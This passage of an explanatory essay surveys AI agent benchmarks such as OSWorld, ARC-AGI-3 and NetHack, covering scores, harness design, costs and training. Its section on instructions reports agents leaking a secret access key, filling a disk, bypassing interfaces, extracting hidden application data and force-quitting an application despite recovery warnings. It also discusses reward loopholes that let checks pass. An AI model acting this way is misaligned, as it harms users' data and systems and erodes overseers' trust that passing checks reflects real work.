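| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 41.8% | 7.8% |

Training seems to have helped the specialists on OSWorld-Verified, where both beat the general Qwen model of about their size. On OpenComputer, EvoCUA leads that Qwen model by only three points and GUI-Owl-1.5 scores below it. The specialists may have learned little beyond OSWorld's programs, but the Qwen model's score also drops steeply on OpenComputer, so the benchmark may be too hard for models this small.

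The best general models are far ahead of these two specialists on both benchmarks. On MiniWoB++ in 2023, by contrast, the full CC-Net was still slightly better than the prompted model. The top general models are probably much larger than the specialists, so this isn't a fair comparison of methods. Specialists backed by a company can come closer. On OSWorld 2.0, Yutori lists its own agent, Navigator n2, with a partial score of 65.2%, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 62.7%.

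### What the companies disclose about training

The main objection to these results is that reward functions may have taught GPT-5.4 and Claude to use computers, a possibility that calling them "general" models hides. If a developer trained its model with RL on thousands of computer tasks, each scored by a script like OSWorld's, then the model learned from reward functions for many tasks much like the user's, even though nobody wrote one for the user's own task.

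The companies confirm only parts of this. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra resulted from work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and mentions "targeted training for professional environments". Fortune (2026) reported that Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, spoke of "training for computer use" when the company presented the model. Anthropic has disclosed less. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on the launch of Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, lists the models' training data and methods as undisclosed.

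These statements are direct evidence that OpenAI trains models for computer use and that it uses RL. They don't establish which programs or how many tasks the RL covered, or whether any of it took place on desktops with automatic checks. Some of it very likely did. Computer tasks suit RL because a script can often check the result, and Srivastava and colleagues had already shown with open models that RL on short web tasks can raise scores on other pages.

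The history of OSWorld also supports this, though not conclusively. The models of early 2024 had been trained on a large amount of text about software, including manuals and forum answers, but they completed at most 12% of the tasks. They would probably have done better if knowledge from text were enough to operate a desktop. But those models were also weaker at reading images and at reasoning, and both abilities have since improved, possibly for reasons unrelated to computer use.

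The case that a prompted model can do a task without help prepared for it is stronger now than in 2023. Kim and colleagues' agent relied on solved examples and hand-written command patterns, whereas a current model can work from a single instruction with an ordinary mouse and keyboard. A user who wants a spreadsheet cleaned up doesn't write a script to check the result.

Training current models still requires reward functions, but the developer writes them in advance, and many users share the benefit. Xie and colleagues spent about 1,800 hours on their 369 tasks, or nearly five hours each. At that rate, 10,000 training tasks would take close to 49,000 hours, although a company could presumably automate much of the work. The effort is worthwhile if the skill carries over to tasks that nobody prepared for. Because models are trained this way, a high score on OSWorld can't support the stronger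 claim that knowledge from text is enough.

Measuring how far the skill carries over would require comparing a model's success on programs it practised on with its success on programs it never saw in training. Outsiders don't have a list of the training programs, so they can only use a crude substitute, the drop in score from one benchmark to another. OSWorld and its scripts have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train on similar tasks. GPT-5.4 nevertheless scored only about seven points lower on OpenComputer than on OSWorld, while the 27-billion-parameter Qwen scored 24 points lower. This is some evidence that the larger model's skill isn't tied to OSWorld, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the OpenComputer tasks were less familiar to it.

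### Repeated runs, cost and time

The 86.0% for Fable 5 comes from a single run. With about 370 tasks, the standard error of such a score is around 1.8 points, so it can't separate Fable 5 from Opus 4.8 with any confidence. A single run also leaves open whether the model would succeed at the same task tomorrow. Suppose that task $i$ succeeds with probability $p_i$ on each attempt and that attempts are independent. The share of $N$ tasks that succeed $k$ times in a row is then, on average,

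$$P_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}, \qquad \bar{p}^{\,k} \le P_k \le \bar{p},$$

where $\bar{p}$ is the average success rate. If the model always succeeds at 86% of the tasks and always fails at the others, $P_5$ is 86%. If it has an 86% chance at every task, $P_5$ is only 47%. For a firm that wants the same report every Monday, these are very different products, and the published score is the same for both.

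Failed attempts cost more on longer tasks. The table shows XLANG Lab's results from June 2026, with each model in its best setting. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the completion rate.

| Model | Tasks completed | Partial score | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | $351 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | $185 |
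| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | $196 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2.40 | $52 |

MiniMax M3's low cost is useful only if someone can tell which 5 of its 100 attempts succeeded. A script checks this on the benchmark, but in an office a person would have to review every expense claim, which could take longer than doing the work. Completion rate therefore matters more than the last column indicates. Past a certain point, extra spending also brought little improvement. Opus 4.8 used about 50% more output tokens than Opus 4.7 and completed 2.4 percentage points more of the tasks.

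Speed has improved more than these costs might suggest. OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra takes about 40 minutes per task on the offline subset, compared with 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra scores higher. Skilled people take a median of about 96 minutes per task on the full set, so Astra is probably faster, though it leaves more of the work undone.

### An instruction in place of a reward

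Outside a benchmark, no script defines success, so the model has to infer from the user's instruction what a good result would be. The instruction partly replaces the reward function, but it gives no feedback on whether an attempt worked and assigns no value to anything the user left out.

XLANG Lab, for example, describes an agent that was told to "push this project to GitLab". It uploaded the project, but leaked a secret access key in one of the settings files. The instruction didn't mention the key, but a careful colleague would have left it out without being told. In an audio-mixing task, an agent noticed that only about 398 megabytes of disk space remained, downloaded 372 megabytes of files anyway and ended up with a full disk. The instruction set no limit on disk use, presumably because nobody thought to write one.

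A reward function can have the same gap. In an example from XLANG Lab, the task is to find the shortest walking route, but the script checks only the places along the way, so an agent that finds a driving route would get full marks. Benchmark developers can look for such loopholes and close them, as XLANG Lab did by having people and coding agents try to cheat. In training, an undetected loophole could teach a model that the method doesn't matter as long as the check passes.

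Some behaviour on OSWorld 2.0 would fit that explanation. Across 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the agents bypassed the visible interface in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden application data in about 14%. One agent repeatedly force-quit LibreOffice and ignored its document recovery warnings. Not all of this is harmful, since reading a web page's data directly may give the same answer faster than scrolling through it. But a user who asks for an expense claim hasn't agreed to every method of producing it. The study also doesn't trace the behaviour to RL, and a model could have learned shortcuts from programmers' writing as well.

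The problem also occurs outside benchmarks. Anthropic's report *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) covers both the company's tests and its own use of its models.

An agent can fill some of the gaps by asking the user. OSWorld 2.0 includes a simulated user who answers questions from a fixed set of facts. In one task, a visa-related form requires financial evidence that the agent can get only by asking this user, and the weaker agents submitted the form without it. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in routine details itself and asks when the answer could change the outcome. Asking fills only the gaps that the model recognises, and the agent that leaked the key did not recognise one.

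Developers can also train models to respect limits that aren't in their instructions. OpenAI has an internal test that uses computer tasks selected to provoke misbehaviour, where lower scores are better. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0%, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 9.5% and GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4%. Astra's score fell to 1.8% when a second system reviewed its actions.

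## Unfamiliar games without instructions: ARC-AGI-3

An instruction such as "delete the cookies that Amazon has stored" specifies the goal, and the model's training data includes plenty about browsers. ARC-AGI-3 removes both advantages. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by François Chollet and Mike Knoop, built its 135 small games for this test. According to ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games come with no instructions, rules or stated goals, so the player has to learn by playing how each one works and what counts as winning.

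*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games in which the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action per turn. The action can be pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a move, or clicking a cell. Nothing changes while the player thinks. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols and tried to avoid any likeness to existing games. They assumed only very basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and collide, or that something on the screen may have a goal of its own.

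A language model receives the grid as text, with a prompt that does little more than tell it that it is playing a game and should win. It can also see which level it is on, and reaching the next one is the only success signal.

In the game ls20, for example, the player moves around a map and has to transform a symbol several times so that it matches a target, then bring it to the target. A newcomer knows none of this, not even which coloured cells the keys will move. The first level is deliberately easy, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

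### How the score works

The score depends on how few actions a player needs on first contact with a game. If the human baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level's score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^{2}\right).$$

Suppose the baseline is 20 actions. A model that takes 40 earns 25%, and one that takes 200 would earn 1%. In practice, official runs never produce that 1%, because ARC Prize stops the model at five times the baseline, so a completed level earns at least 4%. Thinking costs nothing, since only moves in the game count as actions. (The formula printed in the paper applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 132%, but the paper's text puts the maximum at 115%.)

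Later levels count more toward a game's score. In a game with five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5. If a model matches the baseline on the first three levels, needs twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, its score is $(1+2+3+4\times 0.25)/15$, or about 47%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so speed on the early levels doesn't make up for missing the last one. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

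The baseline used to be the second-best human player. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that one lucky choice could set a standard that nobody else could meet, so the baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level. The cap rose to 115% at the same time, and the two changes together raised scores by about half a point.

ARC Prize's slogan that humans score 100% means that, for each game, at least two of the roughly ten members of the public who typically tried it completed every level. In ARC Prize's data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) reached the end, but only 2 of 14 did for the game bp35. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the same logs that the average tester would score 48%, so a model at 100% is well above a typical person.

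### From a trained network to a perfect score

StochasticGoose, a small image-processing network from the team Tufa Labs, won the first contest, in the summer of 2025. It used RL to learn which actions change the picture. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports that it scored 12.58% on three hidden games, while three entries that used language models scored 8.04%, 4.37% and 3.70%. In one of the public games, StochasticGoose clicked nearly 350 times without effect before it learned where clicks worked.

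StochasticGoose didn't need a separate reward function for each game, because it learned from changes in the picture, which any game provides. But it did need a lot of training on the games. It used about 256,000 actions on the 18 levels it completed, or 14,000 per level. The best language-model entry completed only five levels but used about 2,400 actions for each. ARC Prize concluded that random search worked too well on some of the preview games, so for the full benchmark it aimed for levels that random play would solve at most once in 10,000 tries.

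When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best language model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The table shows scores since then on the semi-private set, 55 hidden games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models. It has one column for each of the two harnesses ARC Prize now uses. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the Standard harness carries forward notes the model has chosen to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning between calls and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

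| Model | Date (2026) | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not listed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | not listed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

*Claude Opus 5* (ARC Prize, 2026) gives the July score for Opus 5, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores for GPT-6 Astra. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the standard score of 81.2% for Fable 5.2. Fable's standard score may have changed, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's November post on Fable 5.2 quotes ARC Prize at 79%. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't name the harness, but it must be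 the adapter if the standard score is 81.2%. By late November, the researcher Samuel Albanie was declaring the benchmark dead, in a remark quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Some models still score low on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists Claude Haiku 5.5 at 2.8% in October, Grok 4.7 at 10.1% in September and Inkling 2 Small at 2.6% in November. Haiku scores 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier test with static puzzles, so a model that is fairly good at working out a rule from examples may not be able to find one by acting.

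### What GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 got wrong

GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize used coding agents to compare 160 replays and reasoning traces with a correct strategy for each game, and people then checked the findings.

Most often, the models noticed what an action did but did not work out its purpose in the game. In the game cd82, the player turns a container and dips it in paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the corner. By its sixth step, Opus 4.7 had seen that one key rotated the container and another poured paint. But it never planned to turn the container the right way and then dip it, and it scored zero.

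The models also mistook the games for ones they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 took ls20, the game with the symbol and the map, for the brick-breaking game Breakout and spent its actions testing rules that ls20 doesn't have. Knowledge from pretraining usually helps a model choose the right action on web forms, but in these games it misled the models when the likeness was only superficial.

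Even completing a level could mislead a model. Opus 4.7 finished the opening level of ka59 in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleports the active character, which happened to work on that level. The next level required the player to push objects and match shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking the targets to fill them and never recovered.

The two models' scores were almost equally low, but they failed in different ways. Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and confidently act on it. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea among several others, then moved on to another guess without using it. This comparison of their failures is a little uncertain because GPT-5.5 returned no reasoning in the standard test, so ARC Prize had to take its traces from a separate run in which the model was asked to explain more.

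Some of GPT-5.5's apparent reasoning failures may also have come from the test setup. OpenAI later found that the standard harness discarded its models' private reasoning after every action. Without its earlier reasoning, a model would be expected to keep reconsidering what game it is playing. This doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 stuck so firmly to a wrong theory.

### What Astra did differently

GPT-6 Astra wrote much better notes for itself. In s5i5, a game with coloured mechanisms that extend and retract, it used its own shorthand to record the level, the rotation of a central hub and the length of each mechanism. One note listed three changes in order: extend the mechanism of colour 8 to length 3, retract colour 10 to length 2, then shorten colour 8 to length 1. Another matched each operation to the coordinates of the cell that triggers it. ARC Prize had seen other models write similar but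 less precise notes.

Notes like these address the failure in cd82 because they tie each observed effect to a plan. They form a small symbolic model of the game, which Astra can use to plan a sequence of moves before taking any actions. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a prominent critic of language models, welcomes this as vindication of a long campaign for symbolic world models in AI. Marcus thinks Astra looks impressive and notes reports that it is a genuine advance, but says the key unknown is how robust this ability is.

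Astra also needed less experience than people did. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. It had expected that even an AI able to finish a game would need far more exploration than a person. Human testers, however, had a soft limit of 20 minutes per game. The score also ignores how much a model thinks between moves, so the result reflects how much interaction Astra needs, not how much computation.

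In a separate test, ARC Prize used a harness called PRO-LONG to give Astra a sandbox where it could write and run code. Astra built its own tools for each game. In tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols, it first wrote a program to find paths, then added one for the rules of combat, one to predict the patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. Astra wrote these solvers itself, so they don't count as outside help, as a hand-built planner would. But the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad, so Astra's results in this setup aren't comparable with theirs.

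### Why the harness matters so much

In the notation from the web form, a policy chooses an action from the history $h_t$. A harness seldom passes on all of that history. It keeps some memory $m_t$ and updates it after every turn:

$$a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\,\cdot\mid m_t),\qquad m_{t+1}=U(m_t,\,x_t,\,o_{t+1}),$$

where $x_t$ is everything the model produced on that turn, including its action and private reasoning, and $U$ is the harness's rule for what to keep. The test measures $\theta$ and $U$ together. On a web form, a poor $U$ does little damage, because the page still shows which fields the agent has filled in. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the current frame doesn't show the rules. The evidence for them lies in what happened after earlier actions.

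In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the standard harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each action, keeping only the moves and short visible notes. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell, at most 42 frames fit within that limit. People need around 50 actions for one level of the game vc33, so the harness could drop the start of a level before the model reached its end.

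OpenAI switched on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning between actions, and the other, compaction, summarises old messages instead of deleting them. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

For GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort. Four of them are enough to show the pattern, with costs rounded to the nearest $1,000:

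| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with reasoning set to "none" on the adapter beats Astra at maximum effort on the standard harness by 34 points. If that setting turns private reasoning off, the adapter had no private reasoning to preserve, so the gain at that level must come from its better handling of the history. On the adapter, runs at higher effort also cost less, presumably because a model that understands the game sooner takes fewer turns.

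The harness accounts for only part of the progress. Many reports, including TNW's, compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, scores still rose from 7.8% to 62.7% within two months. Memory helps most when the model records useful information, and Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games even with retained reasoning and compaction.

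### Whether the harness counts as task-specific help

Chollet rejects harnesses that are custom-made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings that the provider didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all customers can use, if the settings and costs are reported. He concedes that this makes comparisons between providers less even.

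By that test, the Provider Adapter is not task-specific help. This seems right, because it adds no information about any game. It also makes the comparison with people fairer, since a person who forgot every thought after each key press would play badly too. ARC Prize still wants the standard score because it compares models under identical conditions, and because ARC Prize believes a truly general system should manage with its own notes. The standard score is reasonable to measure, but the adapter score is more relevant to a firm judging what a model can do in practice.

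Other harnesses are harder to classify. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on games the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of tr87 but stayed at 0% on bp35. ARC Prize takes this as clear evidence that such engineering doesn't transfer to unseen games. But tr87 wasn't one of the three public games, so the result looks more like uneven transfer than no transfer.

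In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced Schema in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and use it to plan. It scored 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and 95% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The general method could suit many tasks. But whenever a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran the game again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. An agent facing a new task would not have an official score to guide such retries. They also used only the public games. ARC Prize rejects scores on these games as evidence of general ability, and to show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves.

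NVIDIA (2026) reported in August that its AVO agent system had raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%, and credited both the system's design and the model. ARC Prize's results still list Opus 5 at 30.16%.

The open-source contest suggests that game-specific engineering is becoming less useful as models improve. Tufa Labs won in 2025 with a specialist trained network but switched to a prompted language model in 2026. ARC Prize (2026) awarded it the first milestone prize for The Duck, in which Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters, plays by writing and running Python. Tufa Labs found that hand-crafted tools made the model worse and that the gains came from letting it see images and from better base models. By December, Faisal reports, the team had won the full contest with 72.56%. This score can't be compared directly with those of the commercial models because contest entries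 have to run offline and face a different hidden set.

### Practice on similar games

As far as anyone knows, no model had trained on the hidden games, but it is unclear whether the companies trained their models on similar ones. ARC Prize believes that models were trained on tasks similar to those in its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. While solving a puzzle from one of those benchmarks, Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, which the prompt had not mentioned. A developer could generate thousands of small games with hidden rules and use RL to reward exploration and planning in them. The model would then have been trained with reward functions written for this type of game, even if none were written for the test games themselves.

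Guanghan Ning keeps a private benchmark of interactive puzzle games called Witness. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved far less over Opus 4.8 on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3, and statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before its first move, but did worse than Opus 4.8 on one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on data from the genre, although the results don't establish what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that they don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning.

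ARC Prize deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones, so practicing on imitations of the public games wouldn't have taught a model the hidden games' rules. It could have taught a model how to investigate an unfamiliar game, in which case that skill didn't come from text alone. The near-perfect scores are therefore strong evidence that current models can learn an unfamiliar game without training on it, but weak evidence about how they acquired that ability.

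### Cost, and what the games leave out

ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for a 90-minute session, in which they tried about nine games, plus $5 for each game they completed. That is roughly $12.78 per attempt before bonuses. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 each. Counting only completed games narrows the gap. At the 42% completion rate from the public games, each one costs about $35 in fees and bonuses, so Astra was about ten times as expensive. The hidden games are harder for people, which would narrow the gap further. ARC Prize also prices the electricity a human brain uses at 0.067 cents per game, but that figure covers only energy, while Astra's cost is based on OpenAI's retail price.

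ARC Prize does not regard Astra's score as proof of general intelligence. It says the benchmark is tightly bounded, with deterministic mechanics and closed-ended goals, and lacks the complexity of the real world. ARC Prize is working on ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says will test whether models can come up with new ideas and should appear in early 2027.

These limits make exploration easier in three ways. Because the goals are closed-ended, players can see when they have won, whereas the agent that leaked an access key saw nothing on the screen to show that it had done the job badly. Nothing in the games changes until the player acts, so a model can think for any length of time, which would not have helped with the drifting pop-up in OSWorld 2.0. The games are also deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a single trial can show what it does,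 whereas one bad outcome in a game of chance such as NetHack may just be bad luck.

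## Long games: NetHack and learning over repeated play

NetHack is a dungeon game that runs in a text terminal. The player has to reach the bottom of the dungeon, take the Amulet of Yendor from a high priest, carry it back to the surface and offer it on an altar in another realm. The game generates a new dungeon every time, so players can't memorise a route. Many items have hidden effects, and a player may have to drink a potion to find out that it causes paralysis. Death is permanent, and the next game starts from nothing. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) report in *BALROG* that a full game lasts 10,000 to 100,000 turns and that people can take years to master it, even with online guides.

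The length of the game alone makes winning hard. If each of $T$ decisions has a probability $q$ of killing the character, the chance of surviving all of them is $(1-q)^T$. Over 30,000 decisions, an agent that makes one fatal choice in 10,000 survives only 5% of its games. To survive half of them, it can make no more than one fatal choice in about 43,000. In a real game the risk varies from decision to decision, but an agent that nearly always chooses well can still lose most of its games.

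### Hand-written programs ahead of trained networks

Trained networks overtook hand-written programs in Go and many Atari games, but not in NetHack. AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules, won the 2021 NetHack Challenge at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Hand-written entries beat neural policies by a wide margin, although none came close to winning the game.

RL does badly at NetHack because the reward for winning comes after tens of thousands of steps and gives little indication of which steps mattered. Rewards for partial progress, some of them written by language models, haven't fixed this, and even networks trained on billions of data points from the game made very limited progress, according to Paglieri and colleagues. A programmer can write a bot that fights in a corridor when several monsters attack, while an RL program has to discover that rule through play.

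A few bots have won NetHack. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) reports two such wins before 2020, both on an earlier version of the game. One bot, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick the game's maintainers soon blocked.

The specialist to beat is therefore a program built mostly from other people's knowledge of NetHack. Language models have been trained on much of the same material, so NetHack tests whether they can use it to choose actions.

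### What BALROG measured in 2024

BALROG has six environments. In BabyAI, the player follows simple instructions, such as going to a blue ball, in a small grid world. Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game modelled on Minecraft, and TextWorld is a text adventure with mazes and cooking. In Baba Is AI, the player changes the rules of a puzzle by pushing words around. MiniHack is a set of short challenges built on NetHack's engine, and the sixth environment is NetHack itself.

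All scores run from 0 to 100. NetHack needed a special measure because its own points are a poor guide to progress: players can win with a few hundred thousand points or with several million. Paglieri and colleagues used records of human games to estimate how often players who reached a given point went on to win. If the model gets as far as dungeon level $d$ and experience level $e$, its progress is

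$$100\times\max\left\{\hat P(\text{win}\mid d),\ \hat P(\text{win}\mid e)\right\},$$

with the starting position set to 0 and a win to 100. A score of 7% therefore doesn't mean that the model completed 7% of the game. It means that roughly 7% of people who got that far eventually won. The measure probably flatters a model that runs straight down the stairs, because people who reach the same depth are usually better prepared for it.

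In the first results, now mainly of historical interest, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o led with averages of about 32% across the six environments. OpenAI's o1-preview did best on NetHack with 1.57%, and the best single game ended on dungeon level 3.

Adding pictures often made the models worse, even though most of the games also kept the text description. The published averages exaggerate some of the differences and hide others, because the text-only average includes TextWorld, which has no pictures. On the other five environments, the averages are:

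| Model | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.8% | 35.5% |
| GPT-4o | 30.9% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 30.5% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 25.2% | 25.8% |

Three smaller models also did worse with images. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude gained partly because Anthropic had trained it to use computers, which requires acting on what a screen shows. They also showed the models Crafter with Minecraft's three-dimensional graphics, which the models had presumably seen far more often. Most scores fell slightly, so unfamiliar artwork was probably not the main problem.

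The NetHack games also revealed what Paglieri and colleagues call a "knowing-doing" gap. Climbing the stairs on the first level ends the game at once. GPT-4o said in a separate conversation that this was fatal, and it knew that rotten food was dangerous, yet in play it took the stairs and ate the food. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that knowledge from text is enough for making good decisions. However, the models saw only the 16 most recent observations, a tiny part of a game that can last 100,000 turns. This doesn't explain why a model would eat rotten food, but it must have made long-term planning much harder.

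### From 7% to a win

By early 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached a reported 6.96% on NetHack, more than four times o1-preview's score but still far from winning the game.

GPT-6 Astra won NetHack on September 21, in a run on a public server that lasted 37,140 game turns (Kenny, 2026, *An LLM Beat NetHack*). Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie and won on its third attempt, after coming close on its first. As far as Kenny can tell, no language model had won before. BALROG scores a win as 100%, so one win in three games would give an average of at least 33%, but three games with a strong character don't replace BALROG's standard test.

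Ryan and colleagues describe the wins by bots and by Astra as narrow, dependent on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company with a rival method to promote, but their criticism is fair when it comes to reliability. A single win shows that Astra can win NetHack, but its success rate with other characters is still almost unknown.

Antithesis's own system finds a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons, but its task is different from Astra's. It searches for a sequence of moves that wins in a given dungeon, and if the character dies, it can try a different sequence, whereas Astra had one life per game. Search is the better tool for a company that wants to find faults in a program, but someone playing on a public server can't use it.

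Kenny changed both the model and the harness, so it is hard to say how much of the jump from 7% to a win came from the harness. In January, Kenny built a harness by hand, watched several models struggle with it, and concluded that winning would take a meticulously designed one. In September, Astra wrote its own harness, and Kenny neither wrote nor read any of the code. Human engineering therefore explains little of the improvement, but the harness may explain a lot. It stored Astra's memory in files, let Astra send several actions at once, and used helper programs for tedious tasks. BALROG's standard setup offered none of these features. Running an older model in Astra's harness, and Astra in BALROG's, would separate the two effects.

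Results from other games suggest that better models are a large part of the answer. The best score on Baba Is AI in 2024 was 44%. Migdał's *Gemini 3.7 Flash, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in August 2026, reports tests on levels from the original puzzle game, Baba Is You. Five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, solved all eight introductory levels on each of three attempts. Four models solved 14 of the 15 levels in the next stage, and none solved the last one. These levels differ from those in Baba Is AI, so the scores aren't exactly comparable. Migdał found no sign that the models already knew the solutions. He also found that harnesses made by a model's own developer could do worse than a generic one, so a specialised harness doesn't guarantee a better result.

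Models' success also depends on the difficulty setting. In the card game Slay the Spire, as in NetHack, chance plays a large part and death ends the run. Frontier models could barely beat it a few months earlier, but Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, found that they now win at least 90% of games on the easiest setting and at most 20% on the hardest.

Death ends a game of NetHack, but a Minecraft character returns to the same world after dying, so agents can correct a program and try it again on the same obstacle. Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, put four agents in a random world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents divided up the work, kept a shared memory and wrote 2,783 programs to control their characters through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots.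 They won after 27 hours and 14 minutes and 605 deaths.

Earlier Minecraft systems either trained on gameplay or combined a language model with planners and skill libraries made for the game. Faldor and colleagues used none of these, but they set the difficulty to Easy. The agents reached the dragon's realm after about 13 and a half hours, then needed another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon.

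### Ten playthroughs with a notebook

Astra's third game of NetHack went better than the first two, but that may have been luck. Testing whether a model improves with experience requires comparing many attempts made after practice with many made without it. The model's weights stay fixed between games, so it can carry what it learns from one game to the next only through text that it or the harness saves.

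Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests this with a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. Epoch AI chose the game because it is obscure, so models are unlikely to have memorised good strategies, and because it needs little spatial reasoning. One playthrough covers the first five days of the campaign and takes an experienced person two to four hours. The player has to discover the 21 objectives.

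A model plays the game ten times. The first eight playthroughs are practice, and its score is the better of the last two. The harness condenses the conversation when it reaches about 250,000 tokens, so the model can only be sure of keeping a specific fact, such as which route leads to a mission, by writing it in its notes.

Epoch AI initially found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 scored about as well at the end of up to 30 NetHack playthroughs as at the start. All three remained far below an expert human's score of 20 objectives.

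A high final score can come from understanding the rulebook well on the first day, so Epoch AI later added a direct measure of learning. It runs the model again with only two playthroughs, tells it that both count, and subtracts:

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\max(s_9,s_{10})\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\max(s'_1,s'_2)\right],$$

where $s_i$ is the number of objectives reached in playthrough $i$ of the long run and $s'_i$ the number in the short one. Both terms take the better of two scores, so the extra luck from having two chances should roughly cancel.

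In July 2026, $L$ was negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other frontier models gained two or three. This is good evidence that current models can learn something from their own notes. They may not learn efficiently, though, because Epoch AI found that extending the runs from 10 to 18 playthroughs added little.

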